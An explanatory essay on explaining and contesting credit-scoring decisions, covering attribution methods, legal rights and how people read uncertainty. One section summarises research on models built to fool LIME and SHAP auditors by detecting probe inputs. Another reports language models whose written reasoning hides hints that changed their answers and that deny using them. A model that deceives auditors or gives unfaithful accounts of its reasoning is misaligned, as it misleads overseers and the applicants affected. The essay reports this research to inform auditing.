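- no missed payment, which lowers the log-odds by 0.6

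All three statements are true, but they lead to different advice. Software usually reports the smallest change, which depends on how it compares percentage points with months. Suppose credit use typically varies by 25 points between applicants and time in a job by eight years. Relative to that spread, 17 months is the smaller change, so the software would recommend waiting, even though time in the job has the smallest Shapley value in the table.

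The two methods can seem to contradict each other. Compared with people who only just passed, the applicant's credit use looks like a strength, but using slightly less credit is one of the easiest ways to get the loan. Both results are correct because the first describes a gap between people and the second describes the effect of a change, but an applicant who receives only one result will not know about this difference.

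Counterfactuals don't reveal the miscalibration either. An applicant who paid down debt to reach 53% would get the loan without learning that a corrected model would have approved them at 60%.

### Disagreement and deception

Data scientists often find that explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 had seen this happen. They had no agreed way to resolve the disagreements, and many chose the method they preferred. A lender with several explanations can pick the one that causes it the least trouble.

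A lender can also build a model that misleads the explanation method. SHAP and LIME, another popular method, feed the model invented cases and record its output. LIME then fits a simple weighted sum to the results near the applicant. Many invented cases look unlike any real person, for example a 22-year-old with 30 years in the same job. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built a program that recognised such cases. It used race or sex to decide real cases and a harmless input to decide invented ones. LIME then reported the harmless input as the main factor. SHAP was harder to fool, but the attack still worked in many cases.

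Counterfactual explanations can also be manipulated. In 2021 Slack and colleagues trained models under which two groups appeared to have equally easy ways to reverse a refusal, but a tiny change to one group's data gave that group a much easier way. An auditor who suspects such manipulation should test the model on pairs of realistic applications, since a model that treats those differently is also treating real people differently.

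### What a list of contributions cannot tell

Even when a model isn't designed to mislead, a feature's Shapley value may not show how a small change in that feature would affect the prediction. Suppose two flexible models both add 0.60 to the log-odds of default for an applicant who uses 60% of their credit, compared with one who uses 30%. In the first model, the risk rises steadily with credit use. In the second, it peaks at 50% use and is still falling at 60%. Credit use has the same Shapley value in both models, but paying down a little debt would lower the applicant's predicted risk in the first and raise it in the second.

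*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a general limit on methods that assign each input a contribution to a model's score. It covers methods whose contributions add up to the full difference between the score and a baseline, and for which the explanation of two models added together is the sum of their explanations. SHAP has both properties. If the model is flexible enough, someone who uses these contributions to predict the effect of a small change to an input may do no better than guessing. Running the model again with the changed input shows the effect directly.

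Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023) showed earlier that if a list of contributions always points towards a change that would reverse the decision, it must sometimes give very different advice to two nearly identical people. For example, if a lender rejects medium-sized loan requests but accepts small and large ones, the best advice switches from "ask for less" to "ask for more" somewhere in the middle.

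### Can an explanation show that the decision was wrong?

An applicant may read a strange explanation as proof of a mistake. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) gives an example based on 1,000 German credit records. In it, a model rejected someone who asked to borrow 1,344 marks but would have accepted a request for 1,382. LIME, an explanation method, also gave the loan amount a positive weight, as if borrowing more made approval more likely.

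If two nearly identical applications deserve the same answer, one of these decisions must be wrong, but the explanation does not show whether the model was wrong to reject the smaller request or to accept the larger one. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that this limit holds even if the applicant is right about what is strange. A similar limit applies to Anchors, a method that finds a short rule sufficient to determine the decision. A strange LIME weight proves even less, because it may show only that some nearby probability is wrong, even though every nearby decision is right. The theorems do not cover Shapley values.

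The example shows what an applicant can infer, not how often lenders make such decisions. It used a decision tree that the researchers deliberately let overfit its training data. The tree classified 68% of new cases correctly, while labelling every borrower a good risk would have been correct for 70%.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as giving people enough information to demand that a decision be revoked. The explanation "with no missed payment, we would have approved" meets that standard if the missed payment was somebody else's, but if it was the applicant's own, the explanation only offers advice for future applications.

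### Evidence that could overturn a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender by its own standards. The simplest is evidence that the decision relied on a wrong fact. They would let applicants enter different values into the model. Someone with a mixed-up credit file, for example, could set missed payments to zero and see the score fall to 10.0%. The lender could hardly reject its own model's result for the corrected facts.

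Disagreement between equally good models shows that some of them are wrong. Suppose a lender trains 100 versions of its model on the same data, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random starting point, and 70 refuse an applicant while 30 approve. If refusal is right, 30 versions are wrong, and if approval is right, 70 are, so at least 30% are wrong about this applicant. The lender happened to use one of the 100. Agreement would not show that the versions are right, because versions trained on the same faulty data could all be wrong.

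The last kind is new evidence that the model does not use, such as a partner's income. Freiesleben and colleagues support it with a proof that the best possible model makes no more mistakes, on average, when it has more evidence. The proof works for a cut-off of 50% but not for cut-offs in general. Suppose 10% of a group would default. At a 15% cut-off, the lender approves them all and is wrong about 10% of them. New evidence splits the group into halves with default rates of 4% and 16%. The lender now refuses the second half, most of whom would have repaid, and is wrong about 44% of the group. Its profit still rises from €100 to €110 per applicant, given the gains and losses that justify a 15% cut-off.

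The pilot provides a different kind of evidence, which the paper's list omits. By the paper's definition, a decision is mistaken if the true risk of people with the applicant's facts is on the other side of the cut-off. A default rate of 12% among people with the same score suggests such a mistake, although people with the same score do not all have the same facts. Retraining the model 100 times would not reveal the mistake if the training data overstated the risk.

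Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably gives people a right to all three kinds of evidence, because it lets them state their point of view and requires organisations to reduce errors. This proposed reading goes further than the explanations the CJEU has described. Lenders would also have to limit how often applicants can query a model, since enough queries would reveal how it works.

### Ranking the methods against the AI Act

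A company that has to choose a method gets little help from the law, which names none. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, ranked ten of them. (XAI stands for explainable AI.) They gave each method one to five points for properties such as faithfulness, stability and brevity, and weighted the properties by how strongly they judged each article of the Act to require them. For Article 86, the right to an explanation, their published points produce these results:

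| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP (SHAP combined with if-then rules) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE (counterfactuals) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also came first for the provider's technical documentation (0.76) and for the information that providers owe deployers (0.84).

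The figures are less exact than they look. ChatGPT first estimated the points, and the researchers then revised them by comparing published studies, without running the methods on a common test. A method that lacks a property still gets one point, worth 0.20, so a method with none of the properties would not score zero. Sovrano and colleagues caution that a high score does not prove compliance.

SHAP's lead depends on its score of five out of five for faithfulness, which is hard to reconcile with the impossibility results. With a three, it would tie with RuleSHAP and DiCE. The researchers found that the rankings stayed stable when they varied the legal weights, but they did not vary the scores given to each method. The ranking also leaves out models that people can read directly, which may be a better choice for credit decisions.

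### Does a language model's written reasoning give its reasons?

Many language models write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before they answer. This passage is also model output, and it may leave out factors that affected the answer. If a bank filed it as the reason for a decision, the record could be incomplete.

Researchers test this by changing the input and checking whether the model's written reasoning mentions the change. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models during training for following hints to wrong answers. The models learned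 to do so more than 99% of the time, but in five of six settings their reasoning mentioned the hints in under 2% of cases.

Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models realistic hiring tasks and varied the signs of a candidate's race and sex. Interview rates differed by up to 12%, but nothing in the models' written reasoning indicated that race or sex had affected the decision. Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such effects in hiring, university admissions and loan approval. Their software proposed factors that might matter, produced pairs of applications that differed in one factor, and looked for factors that changed decisions without appearing in the reasoning. It found several that nobody had reported before, including how formally an applicant wrote.

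Asking a model afterwards how it reached a decision does not reliably reveal the real reasons. Walden reported in January 2026 that reasoning models denied using hints even when experiments showed they had used them.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave a good reply to these findings in August 2025. It argued that most of the hints were too simple to need any written work. When it made the hints so complicated that a model had to work through them in writing, the reasoning almost always showed that the model had used them. Written reasoning may therefore be good evidence of a difficult calculation but poor evidence of a simple influence. This is a problem for lenders, because discrimination law is most concerned with simple influences, such as a name or a writing style.

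A bank that uses a language model should therefore read its reasoning and also test it with paired applications. It needs to run each pair many times, since the answers can vary by chance. It should not copy the reasoning into a refusal letter without such tests, because US law requires the letter to state the factors that actually affected the decision.

### Models that people can read

One way to avoid these problems is to use a model that needs no separate explanation. In the position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that explaining an opaque model with a simpler one is a paradox. If the simpler model matched the opaque one exactly, the opaque model would no longer be opaque. If it does not match, its explanation is wrong in some cases, and the user may not know which.

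This is a strong objection to LIME but a weaker one to counterfactuals. The statement "With no missed payment, your score would have been 10.0%" leaves out most of the model, but anyone who can run the model can confirm it. Afroogh and colleagues would rather have experts test a system's predictions against real outcomes, as the lender did in its pilot.

Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should stop explaining opaque models for high-stakes decisions and use readable ones instead, disputing the usual objection that readable models are less accurate. Rudin had evidence from a 2018 competition in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to explain opaque models of home-equity loans. Rudin's team entered a readable model that was about as accurate as the best opaque ones.

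Later evidence mostly supports Rudin for data that fit in a table. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability in 68,500 runs. An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results. The finding does not extend to images or free text, where a curve for each pixel or word would mean little. An additive model with 500 inputs is also too large to read in practice.

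A readable model can expose errors that an accuracy test would miss. Caruana and colleagues (2015) trained an additive model on the records of about 14,000 pneumonia patients. It ranked patients by risk slightly better than an opaque alternative (a ranking score of 0.86 against 0.85). Its curves showed that asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. Fewer patients with asthma had died because hospitals had given them intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home might have sent these patients away untreated. Doctors could see the error and remove it. However, reading a model does not reveal miscalibration, as the loan formula shows.

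### Explanation or justification?

Some legal scholars think the search for a better explanation method misses the purpose of the law. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, points out that judges give reasons based on facts and law, which the parties can challenge, and that nobody expects them to describe which neurons fired. A court also cannot justify a judgment merely by noting that an expert reached the same conclusion, and Górski thinks a bank should not be able to justify a decision merely by citing a score. He describes technical explanations that borrowers can't use as a "regulatory fiction", because they satisfy the rules on paper without helping anyone.

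Other work also finds a gap between the law and the methods. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues examined several fields of European law and concluded that each needs something different from an explanation. They found that existing methods fell short in all of these fields, especially in being correct and in stating how reliable the explanation was. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a newer review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber finds that most research meant to connect the law with explainable AI fails to do so. *An Uninterpretable Right* argues that rights to an explanation are misleading because legal and machine reasoning do not match. But when researchers showed several legal scholars explanations of a credit decision in *The explanation dialogues* (2025), the scholars' views ranged from sceptical to optimistic.

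Górski wants lenders to set out the facts, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument connecting them to the decision. He cites European guidelines under which an organisation should also explain why its data are relevant and how it built the profile, including any statistics it used. For the refused loan, the lender would have to defend its use of three facts, its 15% cut-off and its belief that the applicant was above that cut-off. The pilot is directly relevant to that belief, so a demand for justification is more likely to reveal the pilot than a list of Shapley values is.

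But a justification can be persuasive and false. A lender could refuse someone because of a score and then write a well-argued letter about how briefly they had held their job, even though that contributed least to the score. Górski suggests that language models could draft the justifications, with fixed rules to guard against invented facts. This also calls for care, because the experiments on written reasoning show that a model can write a plausible argument that leaves out what changed its answer.

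The lender therefore needs to give the applicant a justification they can challenge, and to keep a log and a computed explanation so that a reviewer can check whether the reasons in the letter decided the case. For a model as simple as the loan formula, that check takes a few lines of arithmetic. For an opaque model, if the lender kept the model and its inputs, the reviewer can change each fact named in the letter, rerun the model and see whether the decision changes.

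## Do people understand the uncertainty they are shown?

Telling the refused applicant that about 12% of people with the same score defaulted would help only if the applicant understood the figure. A loan officer deciding whether to overrule the software and a supervisor judging thousands of decisions at once also have to understand it. In experiments, people often misread probabilities. Showing them a model's confidence tends to change how much they rely on the model, but often does not make their decisions more accurate.

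### Five ways to state a risk

The lender could report the pilot's result in several formats.

| Format | Wording for people with the applicant's score |
|---|---|
| Percentage | "12% defaulted" |
| Frequency | "120 of 1,000 people defaulted" |
| Range | "The default rate is probably between 10% and 14%" |
| Words | "Default is unlikely" |
| Prediction set | "Repay", or "repay or default" if the model cannot exclude either |

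Readers may misunderstand a percentage if they aren't told what it is a percentage of. In 2005 Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people in five cities what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" meant. New York was the only city where most people chose the forecasters' meaning, that it rains on 30% of the days with such a forecast. Others thought it would rain for 30% of the day, or over 30% of the area.

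Words for probability are even vaguer. The UN's climate panel uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90%. Budescu and colleagues (2014) asked people in 24 countries what probabilities such phrases meant, and the answers were generally too close to 50%. Printing the numerical range beside the phrase brought the answers closer to the panel's meaning.

*Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a 2025 review, reports that people may receive advice better when it comes with a narrow range than with a wide one. A lender with outcomes for only 100 borrowers could honestly report only a range of 6% to 18%, which would make it sound less competent than a range of 10% to 14%. A supervisor still needs the wide range, because it shows how weak the evidence is.

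*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that a prediction set does not show which of its members is more probable. A loan has only two outcomes, so an officer shown the set "repay or default" learns only that the model is unsure.

### A positive screening test

Suppose 1% of the women who attend a screening clinic have breast cancer. The test detects 90% of cancers, but 9% of the women without cancer also test positive. What is the probability that a woman who tests positive has cancer?

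Gigerenzer and colleagues (2007) put this question to 160 gynaecologists. Only 21% chose the best answer, about one in ten, while 60% chose 81% or more. The calculation with percentages is

(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) = 9.2%

Natural frequencies make it easier by following one group of people:

| Of 1,000 women | Number | Test positive |
|---|---|---|
| With cancer | 10 | 9 |
| Without cancer | 990 | 89 |
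| Total | 1,000 | 98 |

Nine of the 98 women who test positive have cancer, or about 9%.

The doctors who answered 90% gave the probability that a woman with cancer tests positive, but the question asked for the probability that a woman who tests positive has cancer. The prosecutor's fallacy about DNA evidence swaps two conditional probabilities in the same way. Percentages make this mistake easier because 90% and 9% are each calculated within a separate group, which hides that there are 99 times as many women without cancer as with it. Writing "90 in 100 women with cancer and 9 in 100 without" also hides this difference, although it uses whole numbers.

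After a short training session in natural frequencies, 87% of the gynaecologists answered correctly. Natural frequencies help less without training. McDowell and Jacobs (2017) combined 35 studies and found that the format alone raised the share of correct answers from about 4% to 24%.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Showing uncertainty usually does little to reduce trust, at least if the uncertainty is given as a number. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people, who read figures such as an unemployment estimate with or without a statement of uncertainty. Trust in the figures and their source fell only slightly, and mostly when the statement was in words. The 2025 review also describes the effect of verbal statements on trust as relatively small.

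The effect of showing uncertainty can differ between countries. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty* reports parallel trials in Norway and the United States, where people read about research on whether wearing glasses protects against COVID-19. Adding a margin of error to a plain-language summary made Norwegians find the information less trustworthy. The drop among Americans was smaller and could have been due to chance. Readers who learned of the uncertainty were less inclined to wear glasses, which is a sensible response to weak evidence.

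Professionals may trust a tool more if it displays its uncertainty. In *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, 30 pharmacists used AI to check whether a bottle held the right pills, and half of them also saw a chart of the model's probabilities. By the end, that half trusted the AI about two-thirds of a standard deviation more. The evidence is weak because this difference was significant only on a one-sided test, and average trust during the task (77 against 70 out of 100) did not differ significantly.

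### Professionals who see a model's confidence

A radiologist interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained, "The software will never say that it doesn't know." Developers can fix that by displaying a probability, but this does not reliably improve decisions.

The pharmacists' trial is one of the clearest tests. Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, report how often the pharmacists made the right decision:

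| Situation | No AI | AI without uncertainty | AI with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right pills, correct advice to accept | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right pills, wrong advice to reject | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Wrong pills, correct advice to reject | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong pills, wrong advice to accept | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| All decisions | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

Overall, the pharmacists did slightly better without the uncertainty chart. The chart helped when the AI's advice was wrong, but it led them to reject bottles that the AI had correctly approved. Lester and colleagues call the chart a safeguard against advice to accept the wrong pills. Each group received such advice only 30 times, so the last two figures in that row represent 23 and 25 correct answers.

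The researchers also chose cases on which the model was right only 79% of the time, compared with its usual 98%. The chart did worst when the model's advice was correct, which would happen more often in a real pharmacy. A pharmacy might still want the chart, because giving a patient the wrong medicine is worse than checking a bottle twice.

Clinicians respond when an AI reports low confidence. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) tested 28 breast-cancer clinicians with an AI that was right about 81% of the time. When the AI's stated probability was below 90%, they took longer, and their trust was 0.16 points lower on a five-point scale than when they saw no probability. At 90% or above, their trust did not rise significantly but their accuracy fell slightly, perhaps because they checked less. Everyone saw the displays in the same order, so practice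 or tiredness could explain some of these differences.

Several studies found no gain in accuracy:

- In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), people who saw the AI's confidence accepted less wrong advice but also rejected more right advice, so their accuracy did not change.
- In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians became more confident with the tool, but their diagnoses did not become significantly more accurate.
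- In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explaining an AI's uncertainty changed neither people's confidence in their decisions nor how much they reported relying on the AI.

The format may matter here as well. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) compared showing people no confidence figure, a raw probability, a calibrated probability or a calibrated frequency. Only people shown the calibrated frequency switched to the AI's answer more readily when the model's confidence was higher. But people in all four groups relied on the AI too much.

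There is less evidence from lending. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) found that people deciding on loan applications relied more on the AI, and reported less mental effort, when its confidence was high. The participants had little experience of lending, so trained loan officers might behave differently.

In a field experiment with a Wisconsin court, researchers randomly provided or withheld the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk tool with published weights. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024) found that providing it did not make decisions to impose cash bail more accurate. The experiment did not test whether showing uncertainty helps, because the tool gives scores on a scale without any measure of confidence in them.

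### When the stated confidence is wrong

Most people don't notice when an AI overstates or understates its confidence. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26% of those who used an overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and 29% of those who used an underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident. People using the overconfident AI followed wrong advice 41% of the time, against 28% for people whose AI stated its confidence accurately. The overconfident AI still improved its users' accuracy, but by 7.2 percentage points, compared with 11.9 for the accurately calibrated AI.

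Experts make similar mistakes. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) describes a small test in which specialists looked at images of blood cells, a model's prediction and its uncertainty score. When the prediction was wrong, they agreed with it in 12 of 30 responses. Some of those wrong predictions had low uncertainty scores, which were themselves misleading.

### Do prediction sets work better?

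*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial in which some people saw conformal sets, which grow when the model is less sure, and others saw fixed-size sets that contained the right answer equally often. The people who saw conformal sets were more accurate.

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) compared conformal sets with a stronger alternative, a short list of the most probable labels with their percentages. In an experiment with 600 people, participants labelled images like those in the model's training data less accurately with the sets than with the list. On unfamiliar images, where the percentages were badly calibrated, they did better with the sets. A hospital that has just bought a tool tested elsewhere is closer to the second situation,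 and might benefit from sets until it has enough outcomes to correct the probabilities.

Prediction sets can also contain distracting classes. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets with the labels that several experts gave each image of cervical cells. The sets reliably included the true class, but often added classes that the experts thought unlikely.

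### Human review as a safeguard

The law relies heavily on human reviewers, as in the GDPR's right to human intervention. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which has been postponed, will require providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice despite evidence against it.

The bias can be strong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. The first ten suggestions were always right, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Real tools may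 not behave like that, so these figures don't measure how often people follow bad advice in practice.

Other doctors rely on AI too little. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* studied dermatologists who made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. They kept their answer 86% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong, but adopted the AI's answer only 10% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right. Deciding before seeing the advice may protect people from its errors but also make them lose most of its benefit.

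Override rates outside the laboratory also vary, and a high rate is not necessarily a good sign. Van der Sijs and colleagues found in 2006 that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. In a 2023 study of bail decisions, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. A bank that counts its officers' overrides can therefore confirm that they use this power, but it can't tell from the count whether the overrides improve decisions.

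Financial regulators voiced doubts about human review of AI in 2026. In May, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, put more weight on overall accountability than on checking individual outputs of generative AI. FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* reported that the Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, said in June that having a person in the loop for every action of an AI agent was "unlikely to be realistic".

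In a June draft, the Financial Stability Board called it a common misconception about AI that human involvement ensures effective oversight. The Board still recommended oversight by people with the ability, authority and incentive to intervene, and said firms should investigate reviewers who approve every recommendation an AI agent makes. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reported that the final version in October went further, asking for more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses and clear triggers for when an agent must seek approval.

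The doubts and the recommendations are compatible. Nobody can read thousands of agent actions a minute, but a person can examine the few that would move a large sum or refuse a mortgage. The FSB's advice on reviewers who always approve should include a test of whether they notice errors, because constant approval is correct if the software is always right. A bank could insert cases with known errors and count how many its reviewers catch.

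### When review helps

Review works best when the reviewer has information that the software lacks. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a US child welfare hotline where a fault made a risk tool display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had the caller's account and the family's records, and could see that the score did not fit. A loan officer who phones an applicant could likewise learn that a missed payment on the applicant's file belongs to somebody else.

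The reviewer's skill also matters. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to help when the person was better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. As models improve, people will be better than the AI at fewer tasks.

Reviewers also need to know when to doubt their own judgement. *Are You Really Sure?* found that people seldom reached the right decision when they misjudged their own accuracy and the AI's confidence didn't match its accuracy either.

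Warning people about an AI's errors may help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 students classified tissue samples for an invented disease with help from an AI. Some were told that it was "80% correct", others that it was "20% wrong", and the rest were told nothing about its accuracy. The first two statements mean the same thing, but the study reports that the warning about errors made people less likely to absorb the AI's bias. Experience is less dependable than a warning, since *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians struggle to learn from outcomes that contradict an AI's suggestions.

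*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found that 11 of 57 studies reported clinicians whose trust matched the AI's competence. Good explanations, confidence signals and feedback on the system's performance contributed to this match. Time pressure was one factor that led people to rely on the AI too much. A bank that gives an officer 30 seconds per file denies the officer the time a useful review needs.

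### Would it help the applicant?

None of these experiments tested whether people who learn that a score was borderline or uncertain contest it more often, or win more often when they do. The nearest evidence is about whether a process seems fair, which does not necessarily mean that it corrects more mistakes. Yurrita and colleagues (2023) showed invented loan decisions to 267 people and varied whether they came with an explanation, human oversight or a way to contest the outcome. Explanations made people feel better informed, and a way to contest made the process seem fairer, but human oversight had no detectable effect.

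There is reason to expect some benefit, since an applicant who sees "16.8%, cut-off 15%" knows that a small correction could reverse the refusal.

But telling people how close they were to the cut-off could also discourage those with the best case for appeal. The distance shows how large an error would have to be to change the decision, but not how likely an error is. Suppose the mixed-up credit file had contained five missed payments instead of one. The applicant's score would have been 69%, far above the cut-off, and a letter describing the result as clear would have made an appeal seem pointless, even though the score with the right file would have been 10.0%.

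A lender could test the effect of such information by adding the pilot's 12% default rate to a random half of its refusal letters. It would then compare how many people in each half contested the decision, and how many of those who did were right.
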